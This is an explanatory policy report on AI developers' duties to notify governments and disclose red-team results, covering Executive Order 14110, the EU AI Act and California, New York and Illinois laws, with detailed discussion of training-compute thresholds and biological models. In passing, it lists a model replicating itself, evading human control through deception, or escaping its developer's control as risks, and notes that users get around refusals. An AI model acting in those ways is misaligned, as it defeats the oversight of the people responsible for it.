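# Notification and safety-test disclosure duties for developers of foundation models that could harm public health

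## Where the duty came from and what it asks

On October 30, 2023, President Joe Biden signed an executive order that told companies building the most capable artificial intelligence to report to the US government. That day's White House fact sheet, *President Biden Issues Executive Order on Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2023), said that developers of any foundation model posing a serious risk to "national security, national economic security, or national public health and safety" would have to notify the government when training the model and share the results of all red-team safety tests. The duty would be compulsory, unlike the safety commitments the administration had earlier obtained from 15 leading companies. The Arms Control Association's *Biden Issues Executive Order on AI Safety* counted it among the order's most consequential measures. President Donald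 Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025, but by then the European Union and South Korea had passed AI laws with related duties, and three US states have since done the same.

A foundation model is an AI model trained on broad data that people can adapt to many tasks, such as the model behind ChatGPT. Biden's order never defined "foundation model" on its own, but California's later statute did. According to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an entry in a database of AI laws, a foundation model must be trained on a broad data set, designed for generality of output, and adaptable to a wide range of distinctive tasks. A program built only to read chest X-rays would not qualify, even if many hospitals used it.

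Training is the computing process in which a model learns from data by adjusting its parameters, the numbers inside it that determine its outputs. A training run is one instance of this process. Developers usually follow the long initial run with fine-tuning, which is further training that shapes how the model behaves. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used in training. The figures are so large that people write them as powers of ten, such as 10^26, which is a 1 followed by 26 zeros. California's total includes the compute used for the original run, later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning (training by reward) and any other material modification by the developer.

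A red-team test is a structured attempt to find a model's flaws or dangerous abilities, usually by people who act as adversaries. The White House's *Executive Order 14110* (2023) lists harmful or discriminatory outputs, unforeseen behavior and the risk of misuse among the things these testers look for. Red-teaming in the order's sense therefore includes both trying to extract instructions for culturing anthrax and checking whether the model tells a person with chest pain to just rest.

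The order differs from the fact sheet in ways that matter to anyone trying to work out what companies actually owed. It directed the Secretary of Commerce to impose the duty within 90 days under the Defense Production Act, a 1950 statute that gives presidents powers over industry for the sake of national defense. Where the fact sheet has "all" red-team tests, section 4.2 of the order has "relevant" ones, based on guidance that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal standards agency, had yet to write. Until that guidance existed, companies had to include any results they had on four subjects:

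- lowering the barrier to biological weapons for non-state actors
- discovering and exploiting software vulnerabilities
- using software or tools to influence real or virtual events
- the possibility that a model could replicate or spread itself

The order went further than the fact sheet on timing. It covered planned training as well as training under way, and it applied even to companies that had only shown an intent to develop a covered model. The order also refers to public health "or" safety, while the fact sheet uses "and," so a risk to public health alone would be enough.

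### The definition of a dual-use foundation model

The order attached the duty to dual-use foundation models, which section 3(k) defines as models that meet every one of several conditions.

Four conditions concern how the developer built the model. It must be trained on broad data, generally use self-supervision, contain at least tens of billions of parameters, and be applicable across a wide range of contexts. Self-supervision means that the model learns by predicting pieces of its training data, such as the next word of a sentence, without people labeling examples for it. A hospital's sepsis alarm meets almost none of these conditions. Biological models, which developers train mainly on DNA, RNA or protein sequences, fit the conditions poorly because their data are narrow, but the order still applied the reporting duty to them through a separate, lower compute threshold.

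The remaining condition is that the model must show "high levels of performance," or be easily modified to do so, at tasks that pose a "serious risk" to security, national economic security, or public health or safety. Because the risk is that of the task, the condition doesn't require evidence that the model has hurt anyone or probably will. It also covers a model that lacks the ability on release but could gain it with little effort, say through fine-tuning on a collection of virology papers. The order gives no measure of "high," "serious" or "easily." It left the Commerce Department to set technical conditions for reporting and used training compute as a stand-in until then.

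Three examples then show what sort of ability the drafters had in mind:

- substantially lowering the barrier for non-experts to design, synthesize, acquire or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons
- enabling powerful offensive cyber operations by automating the discovery and exploitation of vulnerabilities
- permitting the evasion of human control or oversight through deception or obfuscation

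Section 3(k) ends by including models in the definition "even if they are provided to end users with technical safeguards" meant to keep users away from the unsafe capabilities. A company could not escape the duty by training its chatbot to refuse questions about nerve agents. That seems right for a reporting rule, because a refusal conceals an ability without necessarily removing it. Users find ways around refusals, and someone who steals the model's parameters can try to train the refusals away. Safeguards were still relevant, because section 4.2 required companies to describe their mitigations alongside their test results. The drawback of the rule is that careful and careless developers both have to report. That is a small burden for a duty to inform, but the rule would be harder to defend if meeting the definition triggered a ban.

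### Two ways a model can harm public health

A model can harm public health by giving a person with bad intentions and little training the know-how to make, obtain or release a pathogen or toxin. One such user is enough to cause an outbreak or a poisoning that hospitals and police will notice.

Even if nobody intends harm, a model can also damage public health by giving many people bad medical or mental-health advice, such as a wrong dose, reassurance about a symptom that needed a doctor, or encouragement of suicidal thoughts. Each case looks like an isolated misfortune, so the extent of the harm becomes visible only if somebody counts the cases.

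The wording of section 3(k) could cover both. The three examples follow the words "such as," so they are not exhaustive, and the order does not define "public health." Advising millions of people about their medicines is surely a task that can put public health at serious risk.

The definition, however, covers models that perform well at dangerous tasks, and a chatbot that recommends the wrong dose is performing a useful task badly. A lawyer could argue that bad advice falls within the definition by describing the task differently, perhaps as winning the trust of people in distress or producing persuasive falsehoods about medicine, since a model can be very good at either. But the examples would not support that argument, because the only one directly about health concerns weapons. The four interim testing subjects would not support it either, because none of them is medical advice.

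A different part of Biden's order dealt with everyday harm. According to the White House fact sheet, the Department of Health and Human Services would set up a safety program to receive reports of harms or unsafe healthcare practices involving AI, and would act to remedy them. Because such a program starts from harm already done, officials would learn nothing from it about a model still in training. It is also unclear how much they would have learned about people who consult a chatbot at home and never see a clinician.

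State legislators have since removed much of the ambiguity. In California, New York and Illinois the central term is "catastrophic risk," and the three definitions match almost word for word. Each requires a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve one of a few kinds of conduct:

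- expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- a cyberattack, or conduct amounting to a crime such as murder or theft, without meaningful human oversight
- escape from the control of the developer or user

If 500 people each took a wrong dose on a chatbot's advice over a year, their cases would not count as one incident, and wrong dosing is not on the list. European rules are broader here. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, points out that one person's death can count as a serious incident under the EU regime.

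### Notification, disclosure, incident reports and licenses

Notification means telling a government that a covered model is planned, in training or finished. Disclosure means giving safety-test results to a government or the public. Developers make incident reports after harm or a dangerous event. Licensing means that a developer must get an authority's permission before going ahead.

Biden's order combined notification with disclosure. Section 4.2 required companies to supply information but gave the Commerce Department no power to approve or refuse a model, so an official who learned something alarming from a company's report would have needed another law to act on it. The fact sheet nevertheless said these measures would make systems safe "before companies make them public."

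New York and Illinois have a rule that looks like licensing at first sight. It applies to large frontier developers, companies with more than $500 million in yearly revenue that train models above the states' compute threshold. The *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, as published by the New York State Senate, bars these companies from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement on file. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* has the same rule, with a penalty of $1,000 for each day a company fails to file.

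The filing, however, only registers the company. It must include the company's names and addresses, its major owners, its contact persons, and whatever else the state office requires. Neither statute requires an official to judge the model's safety before the company can file. Neither list includes the start of a particular training run, which the 2023 order was meant to cover.

### The laws since 2023

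These are the main measures, with their status in early December 2026.

- October 30, 2023: Biden signed Executive Order 14110, which contained the notification and disclosure duties described above.
- June 2024: The European Union enacted the AI Act, which set August 2, 2025 as the start of its duties for providers of general-purpose models and August 2, 2026 as the start of the European Commission's power to fine them.
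- December 2024: South Korea's National Assembly passed the AI Basic Act, which took effect on January 22, 2026.
- January 20, 2025: Trump revoked Biden's order through an order of his own, the White House's *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025).
- September 29, 2025: Governor Gavin Newsom of California signed SB 53, which has been in force since January 1, 2026, according to the law firm Alston & Bird.
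- December 19, 2025: Governor Kathy Hochul of New York signed the RAISE Act, and after she signed an amended version on March 27, 2026, as the law firm Wiley recounts in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), the New York State Senate's online statute book gives January 1, 2027 as its effective date.
- June 2, 2026: Trump signed an order creating a voluntary framework under which companies can give the government access to their models before release.
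- July 6, 2026: Governor JB Pritzker of Illinois signed the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, as the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026) reports, with disclosure statements due from January 1, 2027 and published safety frameworks and yearly outside audits from January 1, 2028.

Developers' duties under California's SB 53 began in January 2026. CSIS gives the start date as January 2027, but that is when state agencies must begin their yearly reports under the law.

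Trump revoked Biden's order without replacing its reporting duty. He told two White House officials to review what agencies had done under the order and to rescind, replace or amend those actions as appropriate, so the revocation did not itself cancel all of them. Most state bills on the largest models still take their compute threshold from Biden's order, according to CSIS.

*Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, argues that California, New York and Illinois together have set a de facto national standard, because companies with advanced models will operate in those states as well as everywhere else. That is plausible as long as the state laws stand, but the Trump administration wants many of them overridden. A December 2025 executive order created a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and in March 2026 the White House recommended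 that Congress pass a law preempting those it considers cumbersome.

Congress had not passed a comprehensive AI law by September 24, 2026, when 26 attorneys general urged it to pass one quickly and preserve states' ability to oversee the industry (Illinois Attorney General, *Attorney General Raoul Calls on Congress to Protect Americans*, 2026). Of the three state laws, only California's takes effect before January 1, 2027.

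## Training compute as the test of who must report

Biden's 2023 order defined a dual-use foundation model by what it can do, but nobody can test a model's abilities before it is trained. For the duty to report to begin before training, the drafters needed a quantity that a company could know in advance, and they chose training compute. A company had to report if it was training, or planned to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations. The order set a separate threshold of 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences. California adopted the 10^26 figure in SB 53, while the European Union set its threshold at 10^25.

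### Counting the operations

An operation is one step of arithmetic, such as an addition or a multiplication. Developers estimate the total number used in training, and the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) describe two ways to do so. The guidelines are not legally binding, according to the Commission's *General FAQ*, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them.

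A developer can estimate training compute from its hardware by multiplying the number of chips by each chip's peak speed, the length of training in seconds, and the chips' utilization, which is the share of peak speed they reach. Utilization is usually well below 100% because chips spend much of their time waiting for data from memory or other chips.

Take a company that trains a model for 90 days on 50,000 chips, each with a peak speed of 10^15 operations per second, at 40% utilization:

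- At peak speed, the chips together would perform 50,000 × 10^15 = 5 × 10^19 operations per second.
- At 40% utilization, they perform 2 × 10^19 operations per second.
- Ninety days contain about 7.8 × 10^6 seconds, so the total is about 1.6 × 10^26 operations.

This company is over the American reporting threshold. At 25% utilization, the same chips would have performed about 9.7 × 10^25 operations in those 90 days, and the company would have had nothing to report. The total also depends on how operations are counted. Much of a chip's work consists of multiply-accumulate steps, which multiply two numbers and add a third. The Commerce Department's proposed rule (Federal Register, 2024) told companies to count each such step as two operations. Counting each as one would halve the company's total and put it below the threshold.

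The other way uses the model's size and the amount of training data. For many large language models, training compute is roughly 6 × P × D operations, where P is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens (words or pieces of words). For each token, the forward pass, which predicts the next token, takes about one multiplication and one addition per parameter. The backward pass, which works out how to adjust the parameters, takes about twice as many operations, bringing the total to about six per parameter.

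One of the Commission's examples is a model with 3.8 billion parameters and 3.3 trillion training tokens, for which the formula gives 7.5 × 10^22 operations. A model with about a trillion parameters and 26 trillion training tokens would reach 1.6 × 10^26. Text that the model processes twice counts twice. The formula suits dense models, which use all their parameters on every token. Many recent models are "mixtures of experts", which activate only some of their parameters at a time, so using their full parameter count in the formula would overstate the compute, possibly by a lot.

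The Commission accepts any method if, in the developer's best judgment, the estimate is within 30% of the true figure. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the Commission's Joint Research Centre, recommends asking for both figures. A wide gap between them could be a sign of misreporting.

### Fine-tuning, synthetic data and modified models

Regulators also have to decide which computing counts toward the total. Commerce's proposed rule, like California's law, counted fine-tuning. The EU adds the computing that a developer uses to generate synthetic data, which is training material produced by a model. A developer that generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10 must count the computing used to generate all 100. The EU exempts the computing used to generate synthetic data that the public can access, and the computing used for evaluations and red-team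 tests. The exemption for testing is sensible, since a developer close to the threshold would otherwise have a reason to test less.

In *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), a paper from the Centre for the Governance of AI, Heim and Koessler argued for counting only the compute used in the long initial training run. Fine-tuning usually added about 1% to the total, and at most about 14% in the cases they knew of, apart from one small robotics model. They also thought it impractical to measure again after every round of fine-tuning. Their figures were soon out of date. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, spent about 20% of the training compute for its 2025 reasoning model R1 on the later stages, according to a study by Erben and colleagues, including Heim. The study recommends counting all compute that directly updates the parameters of the model a company deploys.

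Someone who modifies another company's model normally takes on a provider's duties in the EU only if the modification uses more than a third of the original model's training compute. If the modifier cannot find out or estimate that compute, and the model already counts as posing systemic risk, the Commission sets the threshold at a third of 10^25 operations. Few modifications come near these amounts, so a startup that fine-tunes a large model to answer patients' questions would almost never have to notify the Commission, however much it had changed the medical advice. When the original developer modifies its own model, the compute it uses counts toward the model's total training compute.

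### What happens when a model crosses the line

Under Biden's order, a company that used more than 10^26 operations to train a model had to report regardless of what the model could do. The EU presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 operations has "high-impact capabilities," meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. A model with such capabilities counts as posing systemic risk, and its provider must notify the Commission, evaluate the model, assess and reduce its risks, protect it against cyberattack and report serious incidents.

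A provider can try to rebut the presumption when it notifies. It bears the burden of proving, with measured or forecast benchmark scores, that its model is less capable than the most advanced ones. The Commission strongly advises adding details such as the model's size and training data. The provider's duties continue while the Commission decides. Arguing that safeguards make the model safe will not work, and would also have failed under section 3(k) of Biden's order. If the Commission accepts the rebuttal, the duties lapse, but the provider must notify again if the facts change substantially.

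Rebuttal should get easier as the best models improve, because the provider's model is compared with them. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI development, estimates that OpenAI trained GPT-4 with about 2.1 × 10^25 operations. GPT-4 was among the most capable models in 2023, but a new model that only matched it today would be far behind the best. The procedure can therefore correct for an aging threshold, though only one model at a time and at the provider's expense.

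### The case for compute

The argument for using compute depends on a series of correlations. Researchers have found that models trained with more operations make smaller errors in predicting their data, a regularity known as a scaling law. Models with smaller errors tend to do better on practical tasks, and models that do better on those tasks can do more damage if misused. Heim and Koessler defend compute on this basis while conceding that none of the correlations is perfect. Sastry and colleagues (2024) had also proposed compute as a means for governments to govern AI.

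Compute is an attractive test mostly for practical reasons. A company about to spend tens of millions of dollars on chips has already worked out how many operations it is paying for, so it can report a single number before training begins. A developer that cuts its compute to avoid reporting usually gets a weaker model, whereas it might lower a benchmark score while the model keeps the ability being tested. Cloud companies could check how much computing a customer had used without seeing the model or its data.

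A compute threshold also spares small developers, because training compute tracks cost. Heim and Koessler estimate that a 10^26 run costs about $70 million and a 10^25 run about $7 million, counting only chip rental for the final run at an optimistic hourly rate. This protection weakens over time, because the computing power a dollar buys has doubled about every two years. If that trend held, a run that cost $70 million in 2024 would cost less than $20 million by 2028.

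Compute is more clearly linked to public health risks from weapons than to those from bad advice. More capable models attract more users, who rely on them more heavily, so a failure affects more people. But these models also tend to be more accurate. Heim and Koessler say that nobody has the data to tell which effect is larger. A bigger model might recommend fewer wrong doses per thousand questions but, with enough users, more wrong doses overall.

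They therefore want compute to serve only as an initial filter. A model above the threshold gets attention from its developer and from regulators, and evaluations then determine which precautions it needs. The US Environmental Protection Agency similarly checks whether a contaminant exceeds a set concentration before it begins a full risk assessment. A crude measure is tolerable as a filter as long as crossing the threshold has few consequences, and a duty to notify is much less of a burden on a company than a duty to hold back a product.

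### What compute misses

*Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) points out that better data, new architectures and optimization techniques can improve a model without adding to its training compute. As these methods advance, increasingly capable models can fall below a fixed threshold. Heim and Koessler answer that the change is gradual and that regulators can adjust the threshold. Erben and colleagues add that companies have tended to use efficiency gains to train larger models instead of spending less.

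A fixed compute threshold can identify the most advanced models, which will probably stay above it, but it is not a reliable way to find every model that could guide a novice through culturing a pathogen, because the compute needed for that ability falls each year. In principle, regulators could adjust for this by using "effective compute," which accounts for better algorithms as well as the number of operations. However, measuring algorithmic improvement requires experiments that Erben and colleagues consider prohibitively expensive.

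Distillation, in which a developer trains a small model to imitate a larger one, opens another gap. The small model picks up abilities that would have taken far more compute to learn from scratch, but the European Commission does not count the larger model's training toward the smaller model's total. If one company trains both and the larger model is above the 10^25 threshold, the larger one can trigger the duty by itself. The gap matters more when a company distills somebody else's model, because its own total may then stay far below the threshold.

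Training compute also excludes the computing a model uses to answer. Reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1 work through a problem before they reply, and they often do better when they can work for longer. Two models with the same training compute can therefore differ considerably in what they can do for a user. Developers have also become less dependent on ever-larger initial training runs. Earlier GPT models were each roughly 100 times larger than the last, but OpenAI used less compute for GPT-5's initial training in 2025 than for its predecessor's, according to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, which cites Epoch AI.

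DeepSeek's R1 is the best-known example of a strong model trained with less compute than the EU threshold. DeepSeek released it in January 2025 after further training its earlier V3 model, and it competed with OpenAI's o1. In mid-2025, Epoch AI estimated that 33 models had used at least 10^25 operations, none of them DeepSeek's. If that estimate is right, the EU threshold would not have required a notification for R1. The Commission can still designate a model below the threshold on other grounds, including its number of users, on its own initiative or after an alert from the AI Act's scientific panel.

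Sara Hooker, a machine-learning researcher, argued in 2024 that compute is a doubtful proxy for risk and that thresholds based on it may quickly become obsolete. Heim and Koessler, who respond to her paper, largely accept her point about risk and call compute "a very crude proxy" themselves. But they argue that she overlooks its use as a first filter and misdescribes the American and European rules, which mostly use it that way.

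Using a training-compute threshold as a first filter works well for harmless models above it, since their developers lose some time on paperwork and can then be left alone. It works much less well for dangerous models below the threshold, which may never get a closer look.

Events in Europe have so far supported Hooker on obsolescence. The Commission can change the 10^25 threshold by a delegated act, without reopening the AI Act. Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold* that by July of that year France and Germany were already pushing for a higher threshold to ease the burden on their own companies. Erben and colleagues recommended 10^26, arguing that the current threshold catches too many older models that probably pose no systemic risk. Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming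 test* that in April 2026 the Commission had still not committed to an update, although tens of models were about to cross the threshold.

### How many models and companies are above the line

When Commerce proposed its rule in September 2024, it estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded its thresholds for models and computing clusters. All of them were well-resourced technology companies, and the 10^26 threshold was higher than the training compute of "all or virtually all models in use," according to the notice in the Federal Register. The first model that Epoch AI estimates to have passed 10^26 was xAI's Grok 3, released in February 2025, a few weeks after Trump revoked the order.

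Since then the public counts have come from outside government. Of the 33 models on Epoch AI's mid-2025 list, only two have estimates above 10^26: Grok 3, at 4.6 × 10^26, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, at 1.5 × 10^26, which Epoch labels speculative. Epoch could not confidently rule out that another 22 models had passed 10^25. Many developers publish too little for a direct calculation, so Epoch estimates the compute of some models from their benchmark scores. When it tried this on models with known totals, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average, which is enough to put a model on the wrong side of a threshold. A government that receives notifications would not have to estimate compute this way.

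The largest training run Epoch AI knows of is Grok 4's, at about 5 × 10^26 operations. Epoch AI also finds that training compute for frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, so developers may well have done larger runs without publishing their size.

Two forecasts from spring 2025 extend the counts to the end of the decade. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) projects the total computing available for AI and divides it among models of different sizes in the proportions seen from 2017 to 2023. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) bases its forecast on investment in the largest training run. Kumar and Manning's ranges are 90% confidence intervals, while Epoch AI's run from a conservative scenario to an aggressive one.

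| Date | Source | Models above 10^25 | Models above 10^26 |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 (count) | Kumar and Manning | about 30 | 2 |
| Start of 2027 (forecast) | Epoch AI | not given here | about 30 (10 to 80) |
| End of 2028 (forecast) | Kumar and Manning | 165 (103 to 306) | 81 (45 to 148) |
| Start of 2030 (forecast) | Epoch AI | not given here | 235 (61 to 528) |

The two forecasts are not fully independent, because both rely on Epoch AI's database of notable models. Both also extrapolate from years in which developers kept scaling up their initial training runs, and GPT-5 is a reason to be careful about assuming this will continue. But even in Epoch's conservative scenario, where investment levels off and only a few models come close to the largest run each year, 61 models exceed 10^26 FLOP by 2030.

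These figures conflict less with Commerce's estimate than they might seem to, because Commerce was counting companies rather than models. The 33 models on Epoch's list come from 12 developers, and OpenAI and Google account for 14 of the models. A government could receive reports from a dozen or two companies and still have hundreds of models to examine. Commerce expected the number of companies to grow, but said it would update the technical conditions, which might limit the increase.

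Regulators could keep the number of covered models manageable by tying the threshold to the largest training run so far. Kumar and Manning forecast that a threshold at one-tenth of the largest run would cover a median of 14 to 16 new models a year through 2028. Erben and colleagues, who want regulators to concentrate on the 10 to 20 most advanced models, also suggest a moving threshold. Companies would find it harder to know whether they were covered, because that would depend on a rival's training run, which the rival might keep secret. The more serious drawback for public health is that, as the largest run grew, new models with the same dangerous knowledge as last year's would no longer be covered, even though that knowledge would be just as useful to someone trying to make a pathogen.

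## The lower threshold for models trained on biological data

Biden's order set a threshold of 10^23 operations for models trained "using primarily biological sequence data," a thousandth of the general threshold. The drafters did not explain the figure, but they were presumably worried that a model that works directly with genes and proteins might help someone make a pathogen or toxin more dangerous. Such a model needs only a small fraction of a chatbot's compute to be useful.

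### What biological models do

Living things store their instructions in DNA, a sequence of four chemical letters called nucleotides. A protein is a chain built from 20 common amino acids. Developers train many biological models much as they train chatbots. For example, they hide some of the amino acids in millions of known proteins, and the model learns to fill the gaps. Latent Space, an AI newsletter, recounts that the developers of the ESM protein models found the models had also learned about proteins' structure and function without being shown either.

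In 2024, Epoch AI's *Biological Sequence Models in the Context of the AI Directives* sorted nearly a hundred models trained on biological data by task. The prediction models include AlphaFold 2, which predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from its sequence, and the design models include ProGen, which generates new proteins to meet a stated requirement. Evo 2, a later model from the nonprofit Arc Institute, works with whole genomes. According to NVIDIA, its training data contained 8.85 trillion nucleotides from more than 128,000 genomes.

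Most researchers use these models to look for medicines, vaccines and useful enzymes, but others could use the same abilities to cause harm. Developers also have fewer ways to limit misuse, because a protein model works with sequences and cannot identify what the user intends. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, notes that such a model cannot refuse a request.

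*Risk Mitigation for Biological Design Tools* (Rivera, 2025) describes a January 2025 workshop at which several protein designers argued that a model's output is not itself a hazard, because a designed sequence can do harm only after someone makes it in a laboratory and it works. Rivera, then at the Engineering Biology Research Consortium, accepts that designers now have to test many candidates to find one that works, but he expects that number to fall as the tools improve. He would rather catch a threat at the design stage than after somebody has built it.

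### How little computing the threshold implies

A laboratory with 256 chips, each with a peak speed of 10^15 operations per second, would perform about 10^17 operations per second at 40% utilization. It would pass 10^23 operations in about 11 days.

Heim and Koessler's estimate of $70 million for a 10^26-operation run implies that a run at the biological threshold of 10^23 would cost roughly $70,000. A newer survey, Epoch AI's *Expanding our analysis of biological AI models*, puts the cost of 10^24 operations in the "high millions" of dollars, which implies several hundred thousand for 10^23. A well-funded university group could pay either amount, so the biological threshold does much less than the general one to exempt small developers.

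### Which models have crossed it

In a 2024 analysis, Epoch AI found one biological model above the American threshold and more than a dozen others within a factor of ten of it. The model above the threshold was xTrimoPGLM-100B, a protein model trained with about 6 × 10^23 operations on 768 chips between January and June 2023. Tsinghua University and BioMap, a Chinese biotechnology company, developed it, so it was probably beyond the reach of American reporting rules.

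Other models have since crossed the threshold. Rivera puts AlphaFold 3 at 1.38 × 10^23 operations. Evo 2 has 40 billion parameters and was trained on 8.85 trillion nucleotides. Assuming six operations per parameter per token, with each nucleotide counted as one token and used once, its training took roughly 6 × (4 × 10^10) × (8.85 × 10^12), or about 2 × 10^24 operations, some 20 times the threshold.

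| Model | Main use | Training compute | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evo 2 | analyzing and generating genomes | about 2 × 10^24 | calculated from NVIDIA and Epoch AI |
| xTrimoPGLM-100B | general protein modeling | 6 × 10^23 | Epoch AI |
| AlphaFold 3 | predicting structures | 1.38 × 10^23 | Rivera |
| ESM2-15B | general protein modeling | at least 10^22 | Epoch AI |
| RFdiffusion | designing new proteins | 2.14 × 10^20 | Rivera |

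The public data do not allow a full count of models over the threshold. Epoch AI's newer database lists 1,196 models, nearly all released since September 2024, but it has compute estimates for only a small subset, ranging from 10^17 to 10^24. Most of the models have between tens of millions and a few billion parameters. Epoch AI separately found that training compute for the largest protein language models, which learn from sequences as chatbots learn from text, has grown about 3.7-fold a year since 2021. At that rate, compute rises tenfold in about 21 months, so a laboratory that started at 10^22 in early 2024 and kept pace would have crossed the threshold by late 2025. More models than the three above are probably over the threshold, but they are still a small part of the field.

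### "Primarily," "companies" and "tens of billions"

The order did not specify how to measure whether a model's data were "primarily" biological. The obvious method, counting tokens, would exclude general models that also learn a great deal of biology. Epoch AI gives the example of Galactica-120B, a language model trained with more than 10^23 operations on data that included large protein and gene databases. Because most of its data were text, the lower threshold probably did not apply to it.

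The gap could be much larger than that. A general model trained with 10^25 operations typically uses around ten trillion tokens of training data. Epoch AI estimates that public databases hold about seven billion distinct protein sequences. If these average 300 amino acids, at one token per amino acid, they come to about two trillion tokens. A developer could therefore train on every known protein, keep biology to a fifth of the training data, and have nothing to report under either threshold.

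*The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024) warns that a definition based on the share of biological data is easy to manipulate. The developers of a model like xTrimoPGLM could have added slightly more text than protein data, which would have roughly doubled their compute to 1.2 × 10^24 operations, still far below the general threshold of 10^26. Few developers would spend that much to avoid reporting, though. A company is more likely to miss the lower threshold by accident, because it builds a general model that is good at biology and never has reason to think of it as a biological model.

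Agents, which are general models that plan a task and use other software to carry it out, complicate the threshold further. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026), a brief from an industry body, treats the creation of biological tools and their use by agents as part of the risk. An agent and a small design tool might each be unremarkable alone, and neither one's training compute would show what they could do together.

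The phrase "biological sequence data" also makes it unclear whether the lower threshold applies to AlphaFold 3. The AlphaFold models learn from the measured shapes of proteins as well as their sequences, and a developer could argue that shapes are not sequence data.

It was also unclear who had to report models. The order required "companies" to report them, but required "companies, individuals, or other organizations or entities" to report large computing clusters, so a university could have argued that the duty for models did not apply to it. The Commerce Department's proposed rule of September 2024, published in the Federal Register, would have resolved this by defining a company to include any organized group of persons, such as an academic institution or research center. Covering universities matters more for biological models than for chatbots. Epoch AI finds that universities produce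 the vast majority of publicly documented biological models, although companies lead among the most prominent. GovAI's *Managing Risks from AI-Enabled Biological Tools* adds that the developers are spread over many countries, which makes both self-regulation and enforcement harder.

The order also required a dual-use foundation model to contain "at least tens of billions of parameters." Evo 2 and xTrimoPGLM-100B meet this requirement, but most biological models are ten to a thousand times too small. The interim rule in the White House order applied to "any model" above the compute thresholds, which suggests that developers of smaller models had to report anyway. But the underlying duty concerned dual-use foundation models, and the developer of a three-billion-parameter protein model would have had a decent argument that its model did not qualify.

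### What became of the threshold

Commerce did not settle these questions in its proposed rule. On January 26, 2024, it had sent a compulsory survey to companies it had identified as developing potential dual-use foundation models. The September proposal would have replaced this survey with quarterly reports, but only for models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Models trained primarily on biological sequence data would be "addressed in a separate survey," for which Commerce gave no date. Trump revoked the order a little over four months after the proposal, including the instruction that the lower threshold depended on.

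European and Californian lawmakers did not adopt a similar threshold. The EU's 10^25 threshold applies to general-purpose models, and the AI Act treats biological risk as one of the systemic risks these models can pose. A chatbot provider above the threshold must therefore assess whether its model could help someone cause an outbreak, while the developer of a specialized protein-design tool has no matching duty under the rules for general-purpose models. California's SB 53 starts at 10^26 operations and covers only models designed for generality of output. Evo 2 used about one-fiftieth of that compute, so it would fall below the threshold. New York and Illinois also aim their laws at frontier developers, so all three states focus on the risk that the largest general models could help people make biological weapons.

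### Whether compute tracks risk in biology

There is decent evidence that protein language models become more capable with more compute. According to Latent Space, the ESM developers found that what their models learned improved predictably with compute. Biohub's *ESM Cambrian* presents its models as a product of scaling up both data and compute. xTrimoPGLM-100B outperformed the smaller ESM2-15B on most benchmark tasks.

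RFdiffusion, a specialized tool, can design proteins that do not exist in nature, which Rivera considers potentially more hazardous than predicting the shape of a known one. It used less than a six-hundredth of AlphaFold 3's compute, far below the threshold. Rivera also cites ProteinGym, a set of public benchmarks for predicting how mutations affect proteins. Among 72 models with reported results on one part of it, GEMME ranked tenth with only a handful of parameters, ahead of some much larger protein language models.

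Data seem to matter more than compute for biological models. Ali Madani, who leads the protein-design company Profluent, told Fortune (2025) that the scaling laws his company had found were mostly about training data. Epoch AI also thinks that progress depends more on the availability and quality of data than on compute, and suspects that compute matters even less for the abilities that make misuse possible. Heim and Koessler thought a compute threshold might suit language models that focus on biology, but pointed out that specialized tools need about 100 times less compute than general models, so a threshold that covered them would bring many developers into scope.

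In the largest review of the tools themselves, RAND Europe and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, identified 1,131 biological tools and assessed 57 of the most advanced for maturity, availability and abilities relevant to misuse. RAND's *Risk Index Observatory (RIO) for AI Biological Tools* reports that 13 of the 57 received a red rating, meaning high concern, and 15 an amber one. *Global Risk Index AI-Enabled Biological Tools* (Zakaria, 2026) notes that over 60% of the tools in the top category are open source, and that developers can build many biological tools with modest compute and open data. The project did not set out to measure the correlation between compute and risk, but its findings also suggest that a regulator looking for high-concern tools would have to look well beyond those with the largest training runs.

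Biden's order commissioned a study of AI and biosecurity, which led to the National Academies' *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences* (2025). Rivera draws on that report to suggest what should count as a capability of concern. His examples are inferring from a pathogen's genetic sequence how dangerous or transmissible it is, and generating new viruses able to replicate. These criteria apply regardless of how many operations were used to train the model.

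### Using pathogen data as the trigger

If data shape a biological model's abilities, a government could ask developers what data they are training on. *AI and biosecurity* (2024), an article in *Science*, proposed initial oversight for models trained with very large amounts of compute and biological data, and for models trained with less compute on especially sensitive data.

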